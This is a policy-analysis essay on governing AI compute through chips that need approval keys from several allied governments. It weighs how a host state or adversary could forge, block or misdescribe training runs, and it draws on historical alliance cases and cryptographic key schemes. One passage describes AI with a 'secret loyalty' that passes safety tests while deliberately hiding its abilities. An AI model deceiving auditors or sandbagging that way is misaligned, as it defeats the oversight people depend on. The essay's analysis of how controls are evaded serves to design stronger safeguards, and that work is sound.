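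A compromised ally could also tell the host in advance which devices the inspectors would test. The host could then make sure that none of the compromised devices were among them, and the inspectors' chance of finding one would fall from 63% in the earlier example to zero. Lying about test results would achieve much less if the allies divided the testing. If eight allied laboratories each tested an equal share and one passed every device it tested, the chance of detection would fall only from 63% to 58%.

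Silence is harder to detect than a false report. Aarne and Petrie expect national intelligence agencies to look for attempts to evade the controls and probably to report what they find. The Swiss service's conduct is a reason to doubt that they would report it. If an ally discovered a secret data centre and kept quiet, it would add no signature to the host's total, but the host could continue its run and the honest allies would have no reason to investigate.

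### Approving a run under a false description

An approval obtained through a false description is also forged. The Bybit thieves altered software to deceive the signers, but a host that writes the request can lie in it without hacking anything.

A guarantee processor might measure how much computation a run uses, but it can't detect what the host wants the model for. The host could describe a run as medical research and use it to train a model that automates AI research. To guard against a similar risk, Forethought's draft treaty requires oversight to verify that member countries training their own models above 10²⁷ FLOP are not giving those models a meaningful ability to automate AI research. Inspectors would therefore have to judge the model's abilities, and they could disagree or be wrong.

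In the hardest case, everything the inspectors can measure matches the run's description. Davidson and colleagues describe AI with a "secret loyalty", which appears to serve an institution while working for one person. Training it might take the same chips and much the same data as training an honest model. The model could behave well in safety tests and deliberately hide some of its abilities. As of April 2025, they considered this kind of deception basic and easy to discover. They expected detection methods to improve too, but warned that auditors might have weaker AI than the developer, or too little access to its training data. All nine governments could therefore sign for such a run in good faith.

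In Aarne and Petrie's system, the approvers sign rules, not individual runs, so to get an illegitimate run authorised the host would have to misdescribe a change to the rules. The firmware would need regular repairs, and busy officials might come to treat these as routine. The host could then present a change as a repair when it actually loosens the limits for a type of chip that mainly the host uses. Aarne and Petrie know of no clear mechanism for ensuring that rules are neutral between states.

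One proposal is for chips to permanently allow certain workloads, such as running a model that has passed safety checks, once particular authorities have approved them. This would protect users from governments that later abused their power. But if the approved model turned out to have a secret loyalty, the allies could not withdraw their permission.

### Keeping looser rules alive

The host may also be able to extend old rules instead of seeking approval for new ones, because an extension can require fewer signatures. If five of nine approvers can grant an extension, the host needs signatures from four of its eight allies in addition to its own. In the nine-state example, the chance of this is about 0.12%, roughly 25 million times the host's chance of forging unanimous approval for new rules.

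Secretly extending old rules is most useful to the host just after the allies have agreed on stricter ones. Suppose the current rules allow runs of up to 10²⁷ FLOP until 30 June, and all nine governments sign new rules that lower the limit to 10²⁶. The host and four compromised allies then secretly extend the old rules for a single data centre. Until the end of September, the chips there accept runs of up to ten times the new limit, and the host can repeat the extension for another three months.

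An illegitimate run might not need a compromised ally. If negotiations were still going on in late June, five governments could extend the old rules in good faith to prevent a shutdown. A week later, all nine might agree on the stricter limit. The extension would still work on any chip that had not installed the new rules, so the host could delay the update in one data centre and use the old limit there until the extension expired. The signatures would be genuine but out of date, like the approvals that Drift's attacker stored.

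Aarne and Petrie suggest two technical remedies besides a higher threshold. Chips could prove which version of the rules they are running and be prevented from reverting to an older one. This would expose a data centre that had not updated, but the host could claim that its chips had been lost in transit. The allies could then refuse operating licences for the chips reported lost, as long as the host could not renew the licences with its own signature.

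The other remedy is to keep each approver's private key inside a guarantee processor that numbers or dates everything it signs. The processor would not sign two versions with overlapping lifetimes. Aarne and Petrie leave the details to further research. In the June example, the processor might not sign the stricter rules until the honest extension had expired, which would close the loophole but delay the new limit by up to three months.

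### Is one honest ally enough?

If all eight allies must sign, one honest ally can keep the chips idle by refusing, even if the host controls the other seven. This assumes that the hardware is sound and that nobody can get around the rule by using a lower threshold.

Under a six-of-nine rule, four of the eight allies must refuse to sign to block a run. An honest ally might not hear about the run, because the chip only counts the signatures it receives and cannot check whether anyone asked the other governments. The host could send its request only to the five allies it expected to sign. The remaining three could raise an alarm if they found out, but they could not stop the run with their keys.

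If someone copies an ally's key, they can approve a run in that ally's name even if the ally is honest. A host that supplied rigged signing devices to five allies could produce six approvals, including its own, which is enough under a six-of-nine rule. Under unanimity, one ally with a trustworthy device could still stop the run. If all eight allies used rigged devices, the host could approve any run by itself.

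An honest ally can also be deceived into approving an illegitimate run. If each of the eight has an independent 20% chance of being fooled by a false description, the chance that all of them approve is about 2.6 in a million. If all eight rely on the same inspection report, and the host has a 20% chance of deceiving the inspectors, the chance is 20%, whether the rule requires six signatures or nine.

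## How do alliances handle a member they cannot trust with secrets?

Alliances usually keep an unreliable member and tell it less. Each government can do this without an alliance vote, because it controls its own secrets. An ally that holds a key to AI compute is harder to handle this way, because the others may need its signature even when they want to withhold information from it.

### NATO's ordinary defences

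NATO's 32 members protect shared secrets under common minimum standards. Officials need a clearance from their own government before they see anything marked confidential or higher. Registries record who receives the most sensitive papers, and computer systems need approval before they carry classified material. A national security authority in each country applies the standards, and inspectors from NATO's Office of Security check the results. The inspectors depend on these authorities, and Estonia's was run by Herman Simm, who was later convicted of treason for passing secrets to Russia.

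Other rules limit the damage that an untrustworthy member can do. Officials receive information only if their work requires it, and NATO keeps some material, such as American and British nuclear information, in separate compartments with extra controls. Under originator control, the government that supplied a document decides who else may have it.

When inspectors find a weakness, they recommend corrections that the country is expected to make. NATO can't fine a member, and its founding treaty has no procedure for expelling one. It decides by consensus, so a member could obstruct a formal decision against itself. But under originator control, any other member can stop sending its documents to an ally it doubts, without announcing the decision or proving the suspicion.

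### Klaus Fuchs and the atomic talks of 1950

The United States relied on British vetting of Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist and naturalised British citizen who helped develop the atomic bomb there. The atomic project did not tell J. Edgar Hoover, the FBI's director, about Fuchs or the British mission at the time, according to Papers Past's *British Atomic Scientist Is Said To Have Given Russia Highly Secret Information*. American codebreakers later identified Fuchs as a spy from Soviet messages, and he confessed to MI5, Britain's security service. Britain arrested him in February 1950, and a court sentenced him to 14 years in prison on 1 March.

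A US law of 1946 had already ended most atomic sharing with Britain. The United States, Britain and Canada were discussing closer cooperation when Fuchs was arrested, and the talks were suspended. But *What's the Context?* (2020), by a UK government historian, concludes that the case did not change the fundamentals of atomic cooperation. The intelligence relationship between Britain and the United States remained solid. Accusations of British carelessness carried less weight because the Soviet Union had spies in the United States too.

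Britain tested its own bomb in 1952, but extensive nuclear cooperation with the United States resumed only in 1958. Fuchs was only partly to blame for the delay. The United States had been reluctant to share before his arrest, and the diplomat Donald Maclean fled to Moscow the year after it. The Fuchs case mainly gave opponents of sharing a stronger argument for keeping an existing restriction.

### Portugal and nuclear planning, 1974–75

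Allied ministers discuss nuclear weapons policy in NATO's Nuclear Planning Group. Portugal was a member in February 1974 (Hansard, 1974). That April, Portuguese officers overthrew the dictatorship, and the Communist leader Álvaro Cunhal soon joined the government.

*Um Envolvimento de "Baixa Intensidade"* draws on American diplomatic records to describe how Portugal left the group. On 22 October the US secretary of state, Henry Kissinger, told his staff that a government with Communists in it could not take part. An aide, Arthur Hartman, expected no difficulty if the Portuguese withdrew. If they refused, he suggested postponing the next meeting and moving it from Rome to Brussels. Some European governments preferred to wait until after Portugal's elections, and Kissinger had to ask West Germany to support a postponement.

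Kissinger then asked Portugal's president, Francisco da Costa Gomes, to withdraw voluntarily, citing a recent security inquiry that had recommended keeping nuclear documents from Lisbon. By 2 November Costa Gomes had agreed, partly to avoid embarrassing "our American friends". Later that month a Portuguese minister told reporters that nobody had excluded his country and the allies had only postponed a meeting.

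This solution needed Portugal's cooperation. American officials later worried about a more radical Portuguese government that might stay in NATO and insist on its full rights.

Protecting secrets was only part of Kissinger's purpose. He told the West German foreign minister that he was more worried about Communists taking control. On 27 March 1975 he told President Ford that the United States would probably have to "drive them from NATO" whatever happened in Portugal, according to the State Department's *Portugal, 1973–1976*. A week later, according to a Ford Library memorandum (1975), he thought a Communist takeover would be easy to deal with, but feared that a more moderate Portugal would encourage Communists to share power in Italy and France, two allies with large Communist parties.

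NATO did not expel Portugal. In the country's election on 25 April 1975, the Communists won no more than 12 or 13 percent of the vote, as Ford recalled in another conversation, a record of which is in the Ford Library. The Socialist leader, Mário Soares, became prime minister the following year.

### Turkey's removal from the F-35 programme

Turkey was a partner in the American-led programme to build the F-35 stealth fighter. It planned to buy about 100 of the aircraft, and its companies made parts for them. In July 2019, days after Turkey began receiving a Russian S-400 air-defence system, the White House announced that Turkey could no longer take part in the programme. Washington acted because it feared that Russia could use the S-400 to learn how to detect the F-35, without needing to show that Turkey had leaked anything.

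The Pentagon expected to spend $500 million to $600 million moving parts production elsewhere. In December 2020 the United States also sanctioned Turkey's defence procurement agency.

The United States made the decision, which covered a single programme. Turkey stayed in NATO and kept its veto, which it used to delay Sweden's membership for well over a year. Its parliament approved Sweden's entry in January 2024, and within days the US government approved a sale of F-16 fighters to Turkey. A partner that loses access to one secret project can still use its veto elsewhere to get something in return.

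### Hungary and the alleged leaks to Russia

Hungary's partners grew suspicious of it under Viktor Orbán, prime minister from 2010, who kept close ties with Moscow. In 2022 Hungarian journalists reported that Russian hackers had penetrated the foreign ministry's networks, including one that carried classified documents. The government denied the report at the time.

Press reports in March 2026 alleged that Hungary's foreign minister, Péter Szijjártó, had phoned his Russian counterpart during breaks in EU meetings to describe the discussions. Szijjártó denied wrongdoing and defended his contacts as ordinary diplomacy. Poland's prime minister, Donald Tusk, said he had long suspected such leaks and therefore spoke at EU summits only when strictly necessary. Some governments also discussed sensitive matters in smaller groups without Hungary.

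Article 7 of the EU's treaty lets governments suspend a member's voting rights, but all the other governments must first agree that the member has seriously and persistently breached the EU's values. The European Parliament started the process against Hungary in 2018, over the rule of law and democracy, but the governments never suspended its vote. Poland faced a similar procedure, and for years the two countries promised to block any such penalty against each other.

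NATO did not suspend Hungary either. In June 2024 its secretary general and Orbán agreed that Hungary could stay out of the alliance's support for Ukraine if it did not block the others. That arrangement concerned policy rather than secrets, but it shows how an alliance can act without a member that agrees to stand aside.

Orbán lost the April 2026 election, and Péter Magyar succeeded him in May. The new government gives Hungary's partners a reason to share more, but it does not automatically remove any agents or hackers left in the ministries.

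### When do allies act openly?

| Case | What the ally lost | Who acted | How openly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, 1950 | Progress towards closer atomic cooperation | United States | The trial was public, but there was no formal penalty |
| Portugal, 1974 | A place in nuclear planning | Portugal, under US pressure | Its minister denied an exclusion |
| Turkey, 2019 | The F-35 | United States | A public announcement |
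| Hungary, to 2026 | Candid discussion | Individual governments | Mostly informal |

None of the four lost its membership. Turkey is the clearest exception to the quiet approach, and New Zealand is another. In 1986 the United States openly suspended its defence obligations to New Zealand, which had refused visits by ships that might carry nuclear weapons. The United States also cut back intelligence sharing, although New Zealand remained in the Five Eyes.

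Turkey and New Zealand had both announced the policies Washington objected to, so it could respond publicly without exposing an intelligence source or warning a spy. Openly accusing an ally of a suspected leak, however, can reveal how the accuser knows. These cases are too few to show how often allies choose each response, and quiet responses are probably underrepresented because they may stay secret until archives open.

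### Why telling a keyholder less may not help

The Nuclear Planning Group could continue without Portugal. It had already worked without some allies, because its membership rotated when it first met in 1967, according to NATO's *Nuclear Planning Group*. But a chip that needs signatures from nine allies would stop working if one of them were excluded.

A unanimity rule can be more flexible when politicians vote than when a chip requires every ally's key. In December 2023, Orbán left the room during an EU summit while the other 26 leaders agreed to open membership talks with Ukraine. The decision required unanimity, but his absence did not block it. A chip could similarly accept a signed abstention, but the ally would have to use its key to sign it. This would work for a government that wanted to stand aside, as Orbán did, but not for one that wanted to block the run.

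If the other governments withhold details of a training run from an ally they suspect, that ally can sign without understanding the request, which makes its approval useless as a check. It can also refuse, as an honest government probably should, so withholding information could turn a reliable keyholder into one that blocks legitimate training.

Under a six-of-nine rule, the other allies could quietly stop asking the suspect ally to sign. In the nine-state example, removing the weakest state's key roughly tripled the chance of blocking but made forgery much less likely. Quiet exclusion would raise the chance of blocking just as much without making forgery less likely, because an adversary could still use the key.

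#### Suspension and the threshold

As long as the chips still require six approvals, the host state can't get a run approved just by suspending the key of an ally that opposes it. It would still need five other allies to agree and would have fewer to ask. If it suspended too many keys, no run could be approved.

Removing the weakest state becomes dangerous if the allies also lower the number of signatures required. Five signatures from the remaining eight states would still be a majority, but the host would need one fewer genuine approval, and its chance of forging an approval would rise from 47 to 148 in a million.

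When every keyholder must sign, removing one lowers the number of signatures required. A host that could suspend allies by itself could remove each one that refused to sign, even if that meant removing all of them, so the allies would have no real veto.

Suspending a member's key has the opposite effect when the key is used to stop a run. Suppose five of nine governments must vote to stop a run, and exactly five want to. The host can keep the run going by suspending one of the five, without changing the threshold. A rule that lets the host suspend approval keys may therefore be tolerable even if the same rule for stop keys is not.

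### Who should judge an ally unreliable?

The host state may well know the most about an ally's security failures. American codebreakers found Fuchs, and an FBI tip exposed the Canadian officer Jeffrey Delisle. A host with good intelligence could also act before an adversary used a stolen key. Waiting for eight governments to agree might lose that advantage, particularly if the evidence were too secret to share.

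Portugal shows the danger of relying on the host's judgement. In October 1974 the State Department sent Alan Lukens, the official responsible for Portugal, to assess the new government. He recommended aid, but according to *Um Envolvimento de "Baixa Intensidade"*, other officials removed his recommendations before the report reached the top, to make it fit Kissinger's views. West German officials, whom Lukens also visited, were less alarmed than Washington.

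Kissinger expected Soares to fail against the Communists, and in January 1976 he admitted to Soares that he had been wrong. The National Security Archive's *Pentagon Had Contingency Plan to "Seize" the Azores in 1975* (2010) describes this misjudgement and a US plan to take over the Portuguese islands, where American forces used an airfield. If Washington could have suspended Portugal on its own, it might have removed an ally that was becoming a democracy. If an ally had just blocked a host's training run, the host would have an even more direct motive to call that ally unreliable.

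A vote by the other keyholders would make this abuse harder, because the host would have to persuade governments that might fear being next. But the vote could be slow, and some voters might be compromised themselves. Kim Philby, a Soviet agent in British intelligence, had access to the decoded messages that exposed other Soviet agents. Sharing evidence with every keyholder could similarly warn the intelligence service that controlled the suspect ally.

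The voting rule greatly affects whether an adversary can protect a suspect member. In this example, the weakest ally is the suspect and the other eight governments decide what to do about it. If all eight must agree, there is a 34% chance that an adversary controls at least one and can protect the suspect. If only six of the eight must agree, the chance that an adversary can protect the suspect falls to 0.46%. If the host doesn't vote and five of the remaining seven must agree, it is about 0.37%. These figures leave out political bargains that don't require a spy, such as the one between Poland and Hungary.

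A host excluded from the vote could still influence it by threatening the voters or giving them selective intelligence, though it would at least have to convince five other governments. Time is the harder problem, because a thief could use a copied key within minutes. Portugal, with a cooperative president, agreed to leave the nuclear group within about 11 days of Kissinger's staff meeting, while the Article 7 case against Hungary remained unresolved after more than seven years.

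A temporary suspension could combine the host's speed with the other allies' judgement. The host, or any other keyholder, could freeze a suspect's approval key for perhaps 14 days. The key would then work again unless the others voted to extend the freeze. The threshold would stay the same, and nobody could freeze a stop key alone. Under a six-of-nine rule, an unjustified freeze would remove one possible signature but would not help the host approve anything. Under a unanimity rule, it would halt every new approval for two weeks, including those the host wanted. An adversary that controlled one keyholder could cause delays by freezing keys repeatedly, so the rules would have to limit how often each government could impose a freeze.

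## Which designs depend least on the weakest ally?

An alliance depends least on its weakest member when several members can fail without stopping a lawful training run or allowing a forbidden one. Requiring more signatures lowers the risk of allowing a forbidden run but raises the risk of stopping a lawful one, and requiring fewer has the opposite effect. Measures that make keys harder to steal, or stolen keys less useful, can reduce both risks, but most slow the allies down or give an adversary something new to attack.

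The percentages below again come from the invented group of nine allies. Each year, five of them have a 2% chance of being compromised, three have a 10% chance and one has a 30% chance.

### Separate thresholds for starting, stopping and unlocking

The allies could require more signatures for actions that are harder to undo. This table shows one possible set of thresholds for nine keyholders.

| Action | Signatures needed | Chance that an adversary can force it | Chance that an adversary can prevent it |
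|---|---|---|---|
| Pause a run for 14 days | 3 | 1.9% | 3 in 100 million |
| Start a run | 6 | 2 in a million | 0.15% |
| Unlock model weights | 7 | 3 in 100 million | 1.9% |
| Change the keyholders or thresholds | 7 | 3 in 100 million | 1.9% |

The allies can recover from a false pause more easily than from a false unlock. Fourteen idle days would cost about $330 million at a 1 GW site if the chips had no other work, whereas nobody can recall decrypted weights. Changing the thresholds must require at least as many signatures as unlocking, or an adversary could lower the unlocking threshold first.

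A pause is harder to build than it appears in the table. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) point out in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* that a chip's owner controls what information reaches it and could block a stop signal. They conclude that an expiring licence is the only reliable remote off switch. This is a serious problem for MacAskill's kill switches, because many of them would have to work in data centres on the host state's territory.

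The allies could use one-week licences to pause a run briefly. Seven signatures would renew a licence at once. With only six, the chips would stop when the old licence ran out and accept the new one 14 days later. Any three allies could therefore pause a run by not signing, but they would need a fourth to prolong the pause. To prevent repeated pauses, the licence that ended a pause could last 90 days, so three allies could idle the chips for at most 14 days in every 104. These rules need only signature checks and a reliable clock, but nobody appears to have built a chip that applies them.

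### Refreshing key shares

When several holders have shares of one key, they can replace the shares without changing the key. *Proactive secret sharing* (Herzberg, Jarecki and colleagues, 1995) showed how to do this so that an adversary can't combine shares stolen at different times.

In Shamir's scheme, the secret is the height at which a line or curve crosses the vertical axis. To refresh the shares, each holder picks a random curve that crosses the axis at zero and gives each holder one point on it. Each holder then adds the heights of the points it receives to its old share. The new shares lie on a different curve that crosses the axis at the same height, so the secret is unchanged.

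Suppose the secret is 5, any two shares reveal it, and the line is 5 + 2x. The first three holders have the shares 7, 9 and 11. If the random lines add up to 3x, the new line is 5 + 5x and the new shares are 10, 15 and 20. The first two new shares, 10 and 15, still give 5. A thief with the first holder's old share and the second holder's new one would draw a line through 7 and 15 and get −1 instead.

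Herzberg and colleagues note that refreshing the shares of a five-year secret every week gives an adversary one week, instead of five years, to collect enough of them. In the group of nine, the chance of collecting six keys over five years was about 0.65% if nobody replaced them. Refreshing shares once a year would cut it to about 1 in 100,000, if each refresh also drove out every intruder. That condition is hard to meet, because an agent like Herman Simm, who spied for 12 years, would see each new share as it arrived. Refreshing also doesn't help once a thief has collected enough shares in one period to work out the key.

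The method can also restore a lost or damaged share without revealing it to anyone but its holder, which makes accidental blocking less likely. But the original scheme assumes an adversary never controls half the holders at once. For nine holders this allows a threshold of five at most, so its guarantees don't cover a six-of-nine rule. A later paper, *Proactive Secret Sharing with a Dishonest Majority* (Dolev, ElDefrawy and colleagues, 2016), covers groups in which most holders are corrupt.

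Refreshing gives an adversary another process to disrupt. The 1995 scheme needs messages to arrive on time. *APSS*, by Zhou, Schneider and Van Renesse, describes a version that tolerates some attacks that slow computers or delay messages.

Chips that count separate government keys have no common key to refresh, but each government could split its own key among several officials and refresh their shares without coordination among all nine governments. Its public key would stay the same, so the chips would need no update. Some companies that store cryptocurrency for clients already refresh shares this way.

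### Replacing a keyholder without its consent

*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes chips that accept updates to the list of approvers. If seven of nine signatures are enough for an update, the other approvers can replace a compromised ally or give an honest ally a new key after it loses its old one. An adversary that controls the weakest ally must also control two other approvers to block that ally's removal, and there is about a 5.4% chance that it does.

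Replacing the weakest member is better than removing it. Suppose the alliance replaces its weakest state with a tenth country that it chose in advance and that has a 10% chance of being compromised. Under a six-of-nine rule, the chance of blocking falls from 0.15% to about 0.07%, and the chance of forging falls from 1.9 to 0.7 in a million. Removing the weakest state without replacing it would raise the chance of blocking to 0.46%.

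The same update could also install an impostor's key. A host state that won over six allies could register its own key under a seventh ally's name. Each government should therefore confirm its new public key in person, through officials the others already know. Chips without the update would still accept the old key.

Cryptocurrency networks change their signers regularly, as Drift did days before its theft, but for AI chips the idea exists only on paper.

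### Several custodians in each country

A government could divide its key among three officials and let any two of them sign. If an adversary has the same chance p of compromising each one, and the compromises are independent, its chance of getting at least two is

3p²(1 − p) + p³

It has the same chance of being able to keep the government from signing, which also takes two officials. A 2% risk falls to about 0.1%, a 10% risk to 2.8% and a 30% risk to 22%, so dividing keys reduces risk proportionally most for the strongest allies and least for the weakest. If all nine governments divided their keys, the chance of blocking would fall from 54% to 28% under unanimity, and from 0.15% to about 8 in a million under six-of-nine.

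Real gains would be smaller because officials in one country have much in common. If there is a 5% chance that the person who vets all three is a spy who could recruit two of them, the government's risk can't fall below 5%. Adding custodians also gives an attacker more people to bribe or threaten.

Custodians offer little protection if the government itself gives in to a threat. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* discusses splitting a state's votes among independent representatives, but predicts that states would make them vote as a bloc.

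Several smaller countries could also share a key. Aarne and Petrie suggest that smaller states act together as one approver, to give them a reason to join. Sharing a key could also improve security. Suppose the four weaker allies share a key that takes three of them to use, and the chips require that key as well as those of the five strong allies. The chance of blocking is then about 19%, compared with 54% when all nine must sign. Forging still takes eight governments. But each of the four allies would lose its veto and might well refuse.

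### How custodians from many countries guard the internet's root key

Signing devices that need several custodians are in ordinary use. The best-known example involves people from many countries and helps protect the domain name system, which translates names such as example.com into the numerical addresses that computers use. An extension called DNSSEC adds signatures so that a computer can detect a false answer. These signatures form a chain back to a single root key, which the non-profit organisation ICANN manages.

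ICANN keeps copies of the key in signing devices at two US sites, in California and Virginia. Each site has seven volunteer custodians from the internet community. Each custodian has a metal key to a box in a safe that holds a smartcard, and any three of the seven smartcards can activate the signing device. Seven other volunteers hold shares of a backup, and five of them must cooperate to restore it.

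The custodians and ICANN's staff have met about four times a year since 2010 to sign the material for the coming months. They follow a published script in front of cameras and auditors, and no one person can open both safes. Before signing the file, they read out its fingerprint so that everyone can check that it is the right file.

No theft or misuse of the root key is publicly known, and the recorded failures concern availability. In February 2020 the lock on a safe jammed, delaying the ceremony by a few days while a locksmith drilled it open. Two months later, during the pandemic, custodians who couldn't travel sent their metal keys to ICANN's staff, who signed nine months of material at once. This kept the system working, but for that ceremony the staff held the custodians' keys as well as their own. An alliance under similar pressure might let the host state hold its partners' keys,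 much as Axie DAO let Sky Mavis sign on its behalf.

Changing the root key was slow too. ICANN planned to switch to a new one in October 2017 but waited another year because some network operators did not seem ready. AI chips with built-in public keys could cause similar delays.

The ceremonies are still a less demanding test than controlling AI compute would be. A thief with the root key could make false addresses look genuine, but would also have to intercept people's traffic, and many websites have other protection. The custodians don't represent governments or judge whether a request is wise, so a rival state would gain little by making one refuse. A low threshold of three suits this job because a missed signature would do more immediate harm than an absent custodian.

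### Signatures that reveal who approved

A chip that counts separate signatures also records whose keys approved a run. Boneh and Komlo, in *Threshold Signatures with Private Accountability*, call such a scheme accountable and note that Bitcoin users already rely on it when several people control a wallet. In a private scheme, the signature proves that enough keyholders took part but doesn't reveal which ones.

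Accountability helps the allies find a stolen key and discourages a government from secretly approving an illegitimate run, but it also lets a coercer check whether a threat has worked. Under a six-of-nine rule with private signatures, a threatened ally could sign secretly and tell the coercer it had refused, much as a secret ballot protects a voter. The same privacy would let it betray its partners without their knowledge.

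Boneh and Komlo designed a compromise in 2022. In outline, the signers make an accountable signature, encrypt it, and attach a proof that the encrypted signature is valid. Anyone can check the proof, but only someone with a separate tracing key can see who signed. The allies could divide the tracing key so that five of them had to agree to use it. If a thief stole the tracing key, the scheme would become an ordinary accountable one, in which the thief could see who signed but a valid signature would still require the threshold number of signers.

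*Decentralized Threshold Signatures with Dynamically Private Accountability* (2023) objects that the compromise relies on one honest party to combine the signatures and another to trace them. It proposes spreading both jobs among several parties and having notaries approve each trace. Boneh, Partap and Rotem (2022), in *Accountable Threshold Signatures with Proactive Refresh*, combine accountability with refreshed key shares. A chip would need new software to check signatures from these published designs, and none of them reveals whether a government's key was used by the government or by a thief.

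### Duress signals and waiting periods

A duress signal lets a threatened official appear to obey while secretly raising an alarm. Some burglar alarms work this way, with a second code that turns off the noise and calls the police.

Copying this for AI chips is difficult. If the chip rejected signatures made under duress, a coercer could test the signature on its own chip and discover the trick. The chip would therefore have to accept the signature while the official's device sent a separate warning to the other allies. The warning would help if a gang took an official's family hostage, but it would help less if a government were threatened with an embargo, because that government could already call its partners and may have chosen not to.

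Duress signals create a new way to block a run, because a custodian can raise a false alarm. If nine governments have five custodians each, and each custodian has a 1% chance of raising a false alarm in a year, the chance of at least one false alarm that year is about 36%. An adversary with an agent among the 45 custodians could raise one before every important run. No proposal for allied keys appears to include duress signals.

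A warning is useful only if the other allies have time to act on it. They could require two rounds of signatures at least 14 days apart, one to approve a run and one to confirm it. A government that changed its mind could then stop the run by not signing the second time. If it had to send a cancellation instead, the host state could keep that cancellation from reaching the chips.

A waiting period works best against deception. Suppose a host has fooled exactly six governments, and each has an independent 30% chance of discovering the lie within 14 days. The chance that none of them does is 0.7⁶, or about 12%. Waiting is less effective against a thief who has copied six keys, because the thief can use them again to confirm the request, unless each government keeps a second key for confirmations in a different place.

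The host can plan for the delay and use the chips for other work in the meantime. But an adversary gets a second chance to withhold signatures, and could wait until the host has prepared an expensive run before doing so. Some cryptocurrency platforms already use waiting periods, though Drift had none when it was robbed.

### Checking what the allies are signing

Each ally should use its own software, on computers the host did not supply, to work out what a request would make the chips do. In the earlier example of eight allies under a six-of-nine rule, separate checking cut the host's chance of deceiving enough of them from 20% to about 1%.

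The chips could help by ensuring that a run matches its description. In one method that Petrie and Aarne describe, the developer lists every calculation and data transfer in advance. The guarantee processor checks the list against the rules, then checks that the chips follow it. If the allies signed a fingerprint of the list, the host couldn't substitute a different computation afterwards.

Such a list has to be complete before the run starts, which rules out some common model designs. In a "mixture of experts" model, the data determine which parts of the network process each input, so the developer can't list every step beforehand. For these models, the processor could record the steps as they happen and check them during the run. The allies would then approve a set of rules for the run and trust the processor to enforce them. Petrie and Aarne estimate that creating the language for these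 descriptions and a system for checking them would take about 20 person-years.

Even from a perfect list, the allies can't learn what the host wants the model for. Careful checking also takes time, reveals more of the developer's secrets and gives a compromised ally more to base plausible objections on.

### Hardware from different suppliers

Under a six-of-nine rule, an attacker who exploited a flaw in one supplier's signing devices could forge an approval if six governments used those devices, or block a run if four did. The allies would therefore need at least three suppliers. If each supplied three governments, a flaw in one supplier's devices would expose three keys, one too few to block a run and three too few to forge an approval. Flaws in two suppliers' devices would expose enough keys to do either.

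If every key holder must approve a run, a fault in any one supplier's devices can block it, so using different suppliers helps only against forgery. The suppliers also need to be independently owned, and ownership can be hidden, as it was when the CIA and the BND secretly owned Crypto AG together.

Buying different signing devices is possible today, but making the chips' own protection independent of any one country is much harder. Aarne and Petrie suggest nesting several tamper-resistant enclosures, each from a different bloc. They think this duplication might be acceptable if it raised the cost of security from about 5% to 10% of the chip's cost. In another version, each bloc would build the enclosures for the other's chips, which would give it a strong incentive to make them secure. Aarne and Petrie would not do the same with the guarantee processor, because a bloc could hide a flaw in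 it that disabled the other's chips.

More layers also mean more parts that can fail, and a false tamper alarm might permanently disable a chip. An alliance may prefer to vary the signing devices and develop one chip design that all its members can inspect.

### Falling back to limited use

Most of these measures try to prevent a block, but a baseline ruleset would make one less harmful. In Aarne and Petrie's proposal, a chip whose rules or licence had expired would switch to a restricted mode instead of locking down. They compare the baseline to a bill of rights, because no later vote could take away the uses it permits.

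Petrie and colleagues describe two kinds of permitted use. A chip could do anything if it was part of a small enough group with a slow enough connection to the outside. Larger groups could run only work that particular authorities had already approved, such as serving customers with a model that had passed safety checks. If 60% of the chips at a 1 GW site were doing approved work, a three-month lapse would waste about $0.9 billion of computing, compared with $2.1 billion in a complete lockdown.

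The fallback could also make a lower threshold more acceptable. A state that disliked a new rule could stay on the baseline, so it would have less need for a veto. Aarne and Petrie doubt that this would satisfy a major state, which would probably refuse to give up the most advanced AI research indefinitely.

Petrie and Aarne consider the baseline technically very challenging in early versions. The processor would have to verify the size of its group and limit the data leaving the group, or an owner could join many small groups into a large one. The greater difficulty is that nobody could force owners to update the baseline, since its purpose is to guarantee uses that later rules can't remove. An owner who found a mistake in it could deliberately let the chip's licence lapse and exploit the mistake for as long as the chip lasted. They add that the limit is hard to choose, because a generous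 one would leave little to govern and a strict one would be almost the same as a lockdown.

The baseline thus lowers the risk of blocking but raises the risk of misuse. A host would not need any ally's signature for anything the baseline allowed. It might train parts of a larger system separately in small groups, though Petrie and colleagues expect this to limit the system's abilities.

A cruder fallback may be easier to build. Ansari describes a RAND scheme in which a chip drops to 1% of its normal performance when its licence expires. Intel already uses a similar mechanism in processors with features that customers pay to unlock. At 1% of normal speed, a three-month training run would take 25 years. Serving customers would also be 100 times slower, so this fallback would preserve much less of a site's value.

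### Three arrangements compared

The table compares unanimity, a six-of-nine rule, and a six-of-nine rule with the 14-day pause described above. In all three, the chips need a new licence every week. In the first two, a renewal takes as many signatures as a start.

| Question | Unanimity | Six-of-nine | Six-of-nine with a pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that an outsider can forge a start | 1 in 10¹² | 2 in a million | 2 in a million |
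| Chance that the host can forge a start | 5 in 10¹¹ | 5 in 100,000 | 5 in 100,000 |
| Chance that the host can also avoid a 14-day stop | 5 in 10¹¹ | 5 in 100,000 | 1 in a million |
| Chance that an adversary can block runs indefinitely | 54% | 0.15% | 0.15% |
| Chance that an adversary can stop a run for 14 days | 54% | 0.15% | 1.9% |
| The same, if the weakest ally is certain to fail | 100% | 0.46% | 5.4% |
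| Honest allies needed to stop a run | 1 | 4 | 3 for 14 days, 4 for longer |
| Can the others replace a member without its consent? | No | Yes, with seven signatures | Yes, with seven signatures |

Requiring every key gives the best protection against a host state that has captured most of its allies, but the worst against an adversary that wants to delay a run. Requiring six of nine keys greatly reduces the damage the weakest ally can do by refusing, but it lets a host forge an approval with only five partners' keys.

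The pause recovers some protection against the host. If the host had forged six approvals, its chips would stop after a week unless it got a seventh, even if the three honest allies had never heard of the run. But after 14 days the same six keys would restart the chips for 90 days. The pause is therefore most useful when the host has deceived its allies rather than stolen their keys, because one of the six might discover the deception and decline to renew.

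The drawback is that three captured, coerced or merely slow allies can idle the chips. The pause raises the yearly chance that an adversary can do this by about 1.75 percentage points. One 14-day stop costs about $330 million at a 1 GW site, so the expected cost is roughly $6 million a year. The pause also lowers the host's chance of running an illegitimate job without interruption by about 46 in a million. If every interruption prevented the harm, the pause would be worth its cost when an illegitimate run would do more than about $130 billion of damage, which a seizure of power plausibly could. That threshold would rise to about $1.3 trillion if the same keys controlled 10 GW. The calculation ignores deception, against which the pause should help more.

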